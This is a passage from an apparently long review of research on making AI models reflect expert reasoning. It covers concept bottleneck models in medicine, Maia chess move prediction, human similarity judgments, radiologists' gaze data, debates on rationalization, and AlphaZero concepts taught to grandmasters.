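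Espinosa Zarlenga argues that extra information is harmless if it stays separate from the concept scores, so that a person can correct a concept without disturbing anything else. Not all models work this way, and some with unnamed information barely improved when given the correct concepts. Researchers addressed this by inserting the true concepts during training and penalizing the model if its answer was still wrong. After this training, corrections helped the model with 500 unnamed activations, and it predicted the named concepts almost as accurately as the strict model did.

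The practical case for this approach is strong, because an incomplete list makes the strict model's explanation incomplete and its answers worse. Espinosa Zarlenga's further claim, that both models use the named concepts in much the same way, is less well supported. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five activations with the largest weights for each species. But many small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and something other than the 22 named concepts must account for the 26 additional percentage points.

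Stockfish's developers faced a similar choice in chess, and gave up their formula of named concepts for a network without that restriction.

### How accurate the models are now

Bottleneck models can now match ordinary networks. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes one that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, was 86.5% on one set of images and 76.9% on a set from elsewhere, compared with 83.6% and 77.1% for an ordinary network. An earlier version had learned only from images that dermatologists had annotated, which limited its accuracy, so the researchers added an output layer that also learned from images without annotations.

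*AnyBottle* (2026) goes further and uses no concept labels from people. The method adds concepts in rounds, focusing on cases where the bottleneck model's answers still differ from those of its teacher, an ordinary network. On six image datasets, the bottleneck model matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy. But the method selects concepts because they help reproduce the teacher's answers, so its success is not evidence for the concepts that experts name.

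High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts mean anything either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studied bottlenecks added to a network after training. When it replaced the learned concepts with the same number of random combinations of the network's activations, accuracy fell only slightly. With enough random combinations, accuracy approached that of a network without a bottleneck. Similarly, *ReCAP* (2026) found that a model can give the correct diagnosis with an unreliable explanation.

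### Who chooses and labels the concepts

Labels from experts are expensive, so many developers ask a language model to write the list of concepts. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared such lists with general lists that researchers had prepared in advance. Across four image networks, the language models' lists gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower, which the paper attributes to spurious and invented associations.

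A language model learns what people write about a subject but has no access to what any particular expert was thinking, so its list of concepts is like the observers' guesses in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. Comparing its list with one from experts would be informative. If both lists worked equally well, the experts would have contributed little beyond common knowledge in their field.

Other models can also label the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared labels from models that process both images and text with reference labels. For birds, over 90% of the concepts the best model marked as present were correct, and it found over 90% of the concepts that were present. For images of simple three-dimensional shapes, the best model barely exceeded 30% on either measure. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) found that adding expert labels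 for a small part of the data made concept predictions substantially more accurate.

But experts and other annotators do not always agree. In the bird data, a worker's labels for a photograph matched the majority labels for its species on about 82% of concepts. Counting only the labels that workers were most certain of raised agreement to only about 84%, so careless guessing is not the main cause of the disagreement. Some concepts were not visible, and a majority vote also ignores real differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

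People may also choose different concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people identified widely varying concepts, and a model that used them did worse than one that used concepts it had identified itself.

Asking only one expert avoids disagreement. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), a single radiologist defined all 11 concepts and specified how they relate to six diagnoses. The paper defends this choice on the grounds that the concepts are standard and that one radiologist normally writes each report. This is reasonable for producing familiar reports, but radiologists who share a standard vocabulary could still reach their diagnoses in different ways.

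Another approach is to treat people's disagreement about a concept as information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) trains a model to estimate separately how ambiguous a concept is to people and how uncertain the model is for other reasons, such as too little training data. This seems better than forcing a yes or no on a borderline case, but training the model well still requires judgments from several people.

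### Whether people's corrections help

Simulated corrections continue to look useful. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing every wrong concept with the right one improved cancer diagnosis by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications (calcium deposits) and 0.139 for lung nodules. These gains are on the ranking measure that Mahinpei and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the paper stresses that the wrong concepts were already identified in the simulation. A doctor would have to find them and would make some mistakes too.

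Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested real corrections with 705 members of the public. Some participants decided whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts that are open to interpretation, such as "time pressure". Others distinguished two species of sparrow, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

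| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people who saw concepts did better than those who worked alone, but not reliably better than those who saw only the model's answer. Letting people change the concepts added little overall, partly because about a third of those given the option never used it.

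With the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. With the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Corrections may therefore help when a concept is easy to see. However, people chose when to make changes, and may have made them on photographs they understood better. The researchers had also chosen sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, whereas a doctor or chess player can't count on seeing every concept clearly.

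There is less evidence from experts. Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. Seven of them made 93 changes in total to the model's concepts. These changes generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but the model's diagnoses did not improve overall. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently from the participants. Leakage could also explain the result, because a corrected score might no longer carry the information that the model's second part had learned to use. With only 12 participants, the study cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out a modest benefit.

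Larger medical studies have tested showing concepts to doctors rather than letting doctors correct them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that concept-based explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system. In the 2025 study, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But they diagnosed the same images in both phases, always with the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again.

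The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies in which clinicians evaluated concept-based explanations. In the largest, which had 46 participants across six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. This is encouraging for adoption, but a doctor can find an explanation useful without knowing whether it describes how the model reached its diagnosis.

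## Learning from experts' behaviour instead of their words

A concept bottleneck model can describe expert thinking only as well as its developer's initial list of concepts does. Developers can avoid the list by training on what people do, such as which moves they play, which things they treat as alike, where they look and how long they take. Nobody has to explain their behavior, so post hoc explanations can't get into the data. But several ways of thinking can produce the same behavior.

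### Predicting human moves

Most chess engines look for the best move. The Maia models predict the move that a player of a given rating will make, including mistakes. The first version, from 2020, used a separate network for each rating band. Maia-3, which Litman examined, handles every rating with one network. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained it on fast games from the website Lichess, sampled so that every skill level counted equally (*Chessformer*, 2026).

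Maia-3 correctly predicted the human player's move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. The best rival, Allie, reached 55.9%, but it used more than four times as many parameters and some look-ahead search. Players usually have at least 20 legal moves, so random guessing would score about 5% or less.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that no model could match 100% of players' moves, because the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position. Move-matching also looks like a weak test of human-like thinking. The paper reports that a gain of 2.5 percentage points is about half the difference between Stockfish and the original Maia in matching amateurs' moves. Stockfish therefore comes within about five points of a network built to imitate people, although it chooses moves by examining millions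 of positions. Many positions have an obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, that almost any method will find.

The score is also insensitive to differences between individual players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) trained Maia-2 further on particular players' games, but this raised average accuracy by only 0.5%. The paper concluded that accuracy is a limited measure of style.

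### Different rules, same moves

Suppose one player always moves a knight to an outpost, and another always moves the knight as close as possible to Black's king. If the outpost is also the available square closest to the king in every training position, both players make the same moves. A network could learn either rule and match both players perfectly.

The rules lead to different moves in a new position. A white knight on e4 can go to c5, an outpost far from Black's king on g8, or to g5, which is nearer the king but open to attack by a pawn. The first player chooses c5 and the second chooses g5. The network's accuracy can't show which rule it learned until it is tested on positions like this one.

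Something similar happens with the clock. Maia-3 doesn't receive the players' remaining time, and its training data left out moves made after a player first fell below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks based on Maia-3's design and gave only one of them information about the time. The network with this information matched 56.2% of human moves and the other matched 55.5%, so they looked almost equally human.

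The two networks differed more in how often they blundered when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left. People blundered in 11.6% of these positions, the network with the clock in 11.4%, and the network without it in 9.5%. When the researchers kept the positions the same but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the first network's rate fell to 9.0%. The network without the clock was missing a factor that strongly affects people's moves, but its overall accuracy barely showed this.

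Changing one input at a time can rule out some accounts of how people choose, but it can't show that the network and the players use the same method. The network could respond correctly to the clock for reasons that differ from the players'.

Monroe and colleagues found features inside Maia-3 that correspond to forks and pins, although nobody had labeled these for it. This doesn't show that players think in those terms, since AlphaZero also encodes many human concepts and was trained without human games. A more suggestive result is that Maia-3's design predicted moves substantially better when it received the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Players may be following plans they formed earlier. If so, a master who explains a move by saying "outpost" may leave out part of the reason, because the word describes only the current position.

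### Choosing the odd one out

Psychologists can study how people organize what they see using decisions simpler than a chess move. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) notes that people can do this without conscious access to how similar they find the pictures. Two objects count as similar if people tend to pick the third as the odd one out, whatever it is.

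In 2020, Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker published an influential analysis of such choices for pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. Their method gives each object a score of zero or more on several dimensions, with most scores at or near zero. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. The probability that a person keeps objects i and j together and rejects k is then

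exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

where exp(s) means eˢ. A computer adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices.

In an invented example, a cat scores 2 and 0 on two dimensions, a chick 1 and 1, and a banana 0 and 1.5. The similarity is 2 for the cat and chick, 1.5 for the chick and banana, and 0 for the cat and banana. The model predicts that 57% of people will reject the banana, 35% the cat and 8% the chick. We might call the dimensions "animal" and "yellow", but the computer can find them without names.

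*Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior* (Hebart, 2025) describes 49 such dimensions as largely sufficient to characterize people's similarity judgments. Even a perfect model would predict only about 67% of individual choices, because people disagree. After finding the dimensions, the researchers asked people to name them. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used a later version with 66 dimensions to predict brain responses to pictures. It gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples of the dimensions.

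Learning dimensions from people's choices and naming them afterwards reverses the order in a concept bottleneck model, where the names come first. A poor name doesn't affect how well a dimension predicts choices. But the name is still an observer's interpretation, and someone who pairs a cat with a chick may never have thought "animal". The names for the features Poupart found in Leela were also observers' interpretations.

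### Training image networks on similarity

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used these judgments to change how networks represent images. They had noticed that networks often handle close comparisons, such as between dog breeds, better than broad ones. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar colors, textures or backgrounds.

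People's choices covered too few images to retrain large networks directly, so the researchers first built a "teacher" by fitting a linear transformation to an existing image network's activations. They fitted it so that the similarities between images matched people's choices, including how much people disagreed. The teacher predicted 61.7% of new choices, close to the ceiling of about 67%.

They then used the teacher to sort a much larger collection of photographs into clusters. They made new sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher estimate how likely each photograph was to be the odd one out. Other networks learned to reproduce these estimates, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

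To test the result, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people. On broad comparisons, the networks matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time before this training and 66% to 69% of the time afterwards. This was more often than individual people, who matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. On fine comparisons, most networks improved from a range of 46% to 58% to a range of 59% to 63%, still below the human figure of 66%.

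The training also helped with other tasks. When networks classified images after seeing one example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These networks group things more as people do, which is closer to sharing a representation than matching labels would be. It's less clear that they reach their judgments in a human way. Most of their training examples came from the teacher model rather than from people, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for how context changes similarity. For expertise, the larger gap is that members of the public made the judgments, using pictures of everyday objects.

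### Asking experts which cases are alike

Expertise can change which things seem alike. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* gives the example of matching a red apple with either a red tomato or a yellow quince. Most people would probably choose the tomato, but someone who knows botany might choose the quince, which belongs to the same plant family as the apple.

The closest test with medical experts was discouraging for current networks. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist choose which of two chest X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. The radiologist judged 300 such sets. A second radiologist judged 100 of them and made the same choice in 73. Eighteen publicly available networks agreed with the first radiologist 43% to 51% of the time, where guessing would give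 50%. Seven networks trained on named chest findings did so 44% to 52% of the time.

The two radiologists evidently shared a sense of similarity that the networks lacked, and training on radiologists' vocabulary did not add it. However, the labels for the findings were unreliable, agreeing with the first radiologist on only 74% of the X-rays checked. The researchers also weighted all of a network's activations equally when comparing images. Muttenthaler and colleagues got their results only after fitting a transformation to human choices, and the same step might recover the radiologists' sense of similarity.

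Dermatologists' judgments gave a more encouraging result in *Mind the Rarities* (2026). Three dermatologists chose the more similar disease from each pair, and a similarity score from a dermatology model agreed with 78.0% of their choices, compared with 52.7% for a general measure of text similarity. But the dermatologists compared diseases rather than individual patients, so they may have answered from textbook knowledge.

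In *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2026) asked 51 players to sort 15 diagrams. Each diagram served once as the reference, and players decided whether each of the other 14 contained the same motif, making 210 decisions per player. The experts' choices formed four groups: forks, skewers, pins and trapped pieces. Intermediate players produced a similar pattern, while novices sometimes grouped a fork with a pin.

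This result is weak support for chess vocabulary because the design makes any other result hard to get. The researchers picked diagrams to illustrate named motifs and asked players to sort them by motif. A player could do well by naming the motif in each diagram and comparing the names, so the experiment mainly tests whether players know the terms.

A fairer version would show masters three ordinary positions at a time and ask only which is the odd one out. Forty chess positions make 9,880 sets of three, which a modest group of masters could cover completely. By comparison, the 1,854 everyday objects make over a billion sets, and even the 4.70 million responses described in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) cover less than half a percent of them. If "outpost" reflects how masters see positions, their choices should reveal a dimension that separates positions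 with outposts from otherwise similar ones.

### Eye movements, thinking times and brain recordings

Unlike choices and similarity judgments, which record only the result of an expert's thinking, process data record some of how the expert reached it. Radiology has the most developed examples, because researchers can track where a radiologist looks on an X-ray.

In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used recordings of five radiologists and three trainees who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. They blacked out the parts of each image that the reader hadn't looked at and trained seven types of network on what remained. They then retrained only the final part of each network on complete images and tested how well the networks graded the severity of lung disease in 2,897 other X-rays.

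The score, macro F1, combines missed cases and false alarms for each grade, then averages over the grades. Training with gaze recordings from several readers raised it by 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points over training without gaze. With one reader's recordings, the average gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The reader whose recordings helped most on these X-rays ranked last of the eight on images from two other sources. Experts' gaze therefore doesn't seem to provide a single standard to copy.

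The gains may not all come from gaze. Kittisut and colleagues trained only the final part of the comparison networks but trained the gaze-trained networks throughout, and they say they can't separate the effect of this difference from that of gaze. Adding readers also added training images, although five radiologists' recordings supplied 68% more images than three trainees' and helped no more. One type of network got worse with gaze training. The researchers found better grading overall, but did not test whether the networks had come to read X-rays as radiologists do.

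*Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) came closer to copying the process. The team trained a model on more than 30,000 key frames of gaze data to follow the order in which five radiologists looked at different regions. The model was better than several general medical models at locating the findings that a report mentions. But in the recordings the team analyzed for consistency, the radiologists were describing the images as they looked. The order in which they looked may partly reflect what they were saying, or the fixed order of inspection that radiologists learn in training.

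Gaze also doesn't show why an expert looked at something. *From Gaze to Insight* (2025) notes that a look may reflect searching, tiredness or habit, and that knowing where experts look doesn't explain why a region matters. Chess players' eye movements have the same limitation.

Thinking times are easier to collect, because chess websites record them for every move. Dziwniel and Lu's network learned to predict them along with the moves. When players were almost out of time, they took 1.2 seconds on average. The network predicted 1.3 seconds, while the version without a clock predicted 3.1. Across all positions, the network's average error was 2.3 seconds when its input included the player's move, and 3.8 seconds when the researchers removed everything specific to the move. Different moves in the same position therefore take different amounts of thought, which researchers could not learn from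 the moves alone.

Researchers have so far used brain recordings mainly to compare groups of people, although the recordings might seem the most direct target for alignment. Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, scanned 20 expert and 20 novice players while they viewed 40 chess positions. The experts' brain activity represented high-level information in fewer dimensions than the novices' did. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models directly on human brain data, but nobody seems to have trained a chess network on masters' brain recordings yet.

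### Comparing the four kinds of data

| Data | What it captures | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Concepts that experts can name, and some of their deliberate reasoning | Recognition and unnoticed influences; it may also add reasons that played no part | Experts' time for interviews and labeling |
| Choices | The combined effect of everything that influenced the decision | Which of several possible rules produced it | Very low where records exist, as in online chess |
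| Similarity judgments | How people group things, including by features they have no name for | How they use those groups to make decisions | Many short judgments, rising steeply with the number of items |
| Process data | What people look at, what slows them down and which situations produce similar brain activity | Why they look or hesitate, and what the activity represents | Low for thinking times; special equipment and few experts for gaze and brain recordings |

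Because each kind of data has different gaps, researchers can train a model on one and test it on another. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with response times, which they left out of their networks' training. Before training, the networks' uncertainty about broad comparisons barely correlated with how long people took (at most 0.18). Afterwards, the correlations were about 0.5. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the training included how divided people were, and people tend to be slow when a choice is close. Even so, this is a harder test than predicting more of the same choices. If a chess network trained only on masters' moves could predict which positions masters find alike, that would be better evidence of shared representations than predicting their moves one percentage point more accurately.

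## Uses of stated concepts that do not require them to describe thought

A developer might want an AI system to use a chess master's words even though choices, similarity judgments and eye movements may reveal more than those words do about how the master thinks. A player who asks why a network recommends putting a knight on d5 may only want to know whether the move is sound. "The knight has an outpost" could answer that question even if no master ever found a move by thinking of outposts.

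### Reasons that justify a move without causing it

A factor causes a judgment if the judgment would have been different, or less likely, without it. A reason justifies a judgment if it is true and counts in the judgment's favor. In the experiment with two checkmates, familiarity caused players to choose the longer one but did not justify their choice, since the task was to find the shortest win. Conversely, if a master puts a knight on d5 out of habit, "outpost" may justify the move without having caused it. To test whether a factor caused the master's choice, a researcher has to change the position and see whether the choice changes. Testing a justification doesn't require the master, because anyone with a strong engine can analyze the position.

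Philosophers disagree about whether intuitive chess moves rest on reasons. Hubert Dreyfus thought that masters grasp a position as an unanalyzable whole. He accepted that they also deliberate, but held that their deliberation starts from perceptions and actions that involve no reasons. In 2011 Barbara Montero, a philosopher, and Cory Evans, an expert at very fast chess, argued that even the intuitive part of chess is rational. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), Gobet's commentary on their article, explains that they mean rational "in the sense that actions can be justified."

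Montero and Evans mention an international master who still remembered a rule his trainer had taught him in the 1970s, whereas Dreyfus thought that experts abandon rules. But a player can remember a rule without using it to find a move. Montero and Evans also discuss a BBC program, *The Master Game*, in which grandmasters recounted their thoughts while viewers watched the game. A colleague had suggested that these accounts were too perfect to show what the players were really thinking. Montero and Evans reply that the players may have tidied up their thoughts for television.

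That reply is reasonable, but a justification invented later could sound exactly like a tidied account of real thoughts. Being justifiable is also a weak requirement, since a master could justify a good move that someone chose by rolling dice. So even if masters can defend their intuitive moves, that does not show that the reasons they give produced those moves.

Gobet thinks both sides are too extreme and that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, both of which depend on perception. Chassy and colleagues found that stronger players judge positions better after five seconds. That supports the importance of intuition, but players also improve with more time, which supports the importance of search as well. Gobet adds that both sides ignore emotions, which he considers important for acquiring and keeping expertise.

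Each side can interpret the same evidence differently. When Garry Kasparov played several opponents at once, which limited his time for each move, his rating fell from 2,750 to 2,646. Gobet and Simon called this drop slight, but other psychologists pointed out that it would have moved him from first to about 60th in the world.

The argument has continued since. Montero argues in *Chess and the conscious mind* (2018) that players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game. Her evidence includes two small studies and players' own reports, although the accuracy of such reports is part of the dispute. Gobet answered a further article from Dreyfus's side in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, published the same year.

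A developer who only wants justifications for moves does not need to settle whether stated concepts describe experts' thought, but does need to check that the concepts justify the moves. An outpost is usually an advantage, but a knight on one may attack nothing useful, which is why the programmers of the chess engine Stockfish gave some outposts a negative score. If a network picks a move for one reason and displays another, the displayed reason may be good advice about the current position but not help the user predict what the network will play in the next one.

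### Whether invented reasons can improve later decisions

An invented reason might also be useful to the person who invents it. The psychologist Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, uses "rationalization" to mean working out, after an action, what beliefs and desires would have made it rational. People often then adopt those beliefs and desires. Cushman's argument for why the mind does this runs roughly as follows:

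1. Instincts, habits and social norms influence what people do, without any calculation of which action would best serve their goals.
2. These influences are often useful, because natural selection, experience or culture has shaped them.
3. Reasoning works with beliefs and desires, so it cannot directly use the information that a habit or an instinct contains.
4. Asking what would have made an action rational turns some of this information into beliefs and desires.
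5. Adopting them therefore improves later reasoning on average, even though they did not produce the original action.

In Cushman's example, an infant crawls to the edge of a high place and pulls back by instinct. The infant did not believe that heights are dangerous, but could conclude from the action that they are. That conclusion would be true, even though it does not explain why the infant pulled back. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". Inferring a belief from an action in this way resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which the maze experiments used to infer people's goals from their routes. In rationalization, however, people interpret their own actions and may form new beliefs.

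Chess seems a favorable case because masters form their habits over thousands of games with clear results. Suppose a master learned to put knights on squares like d5 because such moves tended to work. If the master later notices the habit and concludes that knights are strong where no pawn can attack them, this belief did not cause the earlier moves. But it is roughly true, and it could help the master plan in an unfamiliar position or teach a student.

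Cushman accepts that rationalization would do harm if people acted only from sound reasoning or by mistake. Someone who wants a cookie, believes the cookies are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room by mistake should not conclude that the cookies are in the living room. The argument therefore depends on how often habits and instincts are better than the person's existing beliefs.

The evidence that people adopt invented preferences is stronger than the evidence that they benefit from doing so. In one experiment Cushman describes, researchers convinced people that they had unconsciously picked one of two vacation destinations. People then liked that destination more than they had before. But they had made no real choice that a useful habit or instinct could have guided, so their new preference can't have contained the kind of information Cushman has in mind.

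The main objection is that false beliefs lead to bad plans. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) argues that Cushman plays down this danger, because rationalization adds errors to the mental map people need for planning. For example, a player who justified the smothered mate as the shortest win, and came to believe it, would have no reason to look for a shorter one.

Other critics accept that rationalization may be useful but doubt that it usually produces true beliefs. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that its value depends on the domain and that it is unlikely to help in many important ones. On this view, rationalization would be more useful in chess, where feedback is quick and clear, than in moral philosophy. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford questions how strong the evidence for rationalization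 is. Some of that evidence now looks weaker. Cushman cites choice blindness as a case of people justifying choices in detail, but the later pupil measurements suggest that many participants had noticed the swap.

Altay and Mercier (2020) see no evidence that rationalizations help people reason or decide better. They think people rationalize to protect their reputations, and that rationalizations then affect behavior because others hold people to what they said. A commentary co-written by the cognitive scientist Sarnecka similarly suggests that rationalization mainly helps by making people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners.

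These two commentaries suggest that a post hoc explanation could also be useful by influencing the expert's later decisions. A master who has told a class that outposts matter may start looking for them, partly to be consistent. The explanation was inaccurate for the original move but would become more accurate for later ones. An AI system has no such pressure to act consistently with its explanations unless its developers create it. If the system computes its answer in one way and its explanation in another, as some of the concept models do, giving the explanation does not make its next answer more predictable.

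### Teaching grandmasters without naming anything

Words are also convenient for teaching. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that grandmasters discuss each other's play using terms such as "fork" and "pin", which chess players have developed together over many games. Without these terms, their discussions would be long-winded. A term can keep discussions short as long as players apply it to roughly the same positions, however they think when choosing a move.

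But the most ambitious attempt to teach people chess ideas from a neural network did not name those ideas. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They published the work in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

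The researchers defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which they represented by a list of weights v, as in a linear probe. To find the weights without human labels, they used AlphaZero's own preferences. Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations and settles on the one it considers best. The researchers compared this line of play with an inferior one from the same search, and looked for the sparsest v that satisfied

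v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and inferior lines. In other words, the concept had to be more present throughout the plan that AlphaZero chose than in the plan it rejected. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

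They then kept only the concepts that they could teach to another network. For each concept, they found example positions in which the same v separated the good plan from the inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement alone removed 97.6% of the concepts. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on others. The student learned more from these examples than from the same kind of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

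The last filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations for positions from grandmasters' games and from its own games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if, at every set size, they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero-game set than from an equally large grandmaster-game set. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original ones passed both filters.

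This test is objective, but it measures what people play rather than what they know. It could count an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom play as new.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles on their own, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers never named or described a concept to the players.

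| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the four players solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The article reports a standard error of 0.12, but given how many concepts rose and fell, it must be at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the estimate of its size is unreliable because there were only four players and about four puzzles per concept at each stage.

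The article calls the study a proof of concept and acknowledges that the players may have learned more generally to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. It argues that champions are less open to this kind of priming because they already search for such moves. That may be true, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters to test it. The researchers did have a comparison for the student network, which they also trained on random positions. Similarly, they could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before the final test.

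The concern is more serious because, in the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one. A player who had already thought of the move could have improved simply by learning that the less natural option was usually right.

One of the puzzles illustrates a concept that has no name. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance did Black no obvious harm, but it weakened the defenses around Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen for two lesser pieces a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles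 for this concept and two of the four new ones.

The researchers could not say exactly what the examples had in common. They loosely described the concept as using tactics against weaknesses for long-term aims, and linked it statistically to familiar ideas such as space. They warned that any description in existing words would make it sound like something players already know.

If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, a teacher can convey a concept through well-chosen examples, without a name or a definition. Michie thought experts trained their apprentices this way, and Polanyi thought players learned this way from masters' games. A developer who trains a network only on named concepts may therefore exclude ideas that people could have learned from it. But examples are a clumsy way to check a model, because a grandmaster who has studied a dozen puzzles may play better without being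 able to say when the network will apply the idea.

### Inventing words for what a model does

Hewitt and colleagues propose new words as the solution, because they assume that people and machines divide up the world differently even where they appear to share a concept. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have reminded researchers that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways they had not yet discovered. By the same argument, a researcher who finds a direction in a chess network that matches "outpost" in 80% of positions should give it another name until someone has examined the other 20%.

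They also showed that a model can learn a new word. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google model, and trained only that word's embedding, using examples of answers they did and did not want. Because they changed nothing else, the model behaved exactly as before on prompts without the word.

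One new word helped Gemma write answers of a requested length. When the researchers asked for that length in ordinary English, Gemma failed on every test question. Another new word made its answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when the researchers asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. After 100 guesses, it had about a 20% chance of having named a randomly chosen number, while random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. The new word improved Gemma's chances substantially.

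Length and variety already have names in English, so these experiments show that new words can control a model better than existing ones, but they don't show that people need new words to understand it. A third word, trained on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly, came closer to capturing a concept of the model's own. When the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference was modest, and the researchers still had to read the answers to work out which qualities Gemma rated highly.

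Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any concept with the words they have, if they use enough of them, but say that long descriptions are hard to use. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could not easily form words like "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also dispute that the gap will close by itself as models improve, saying that systems that surpass people, such as AlphaZero, are more likely to widen it.

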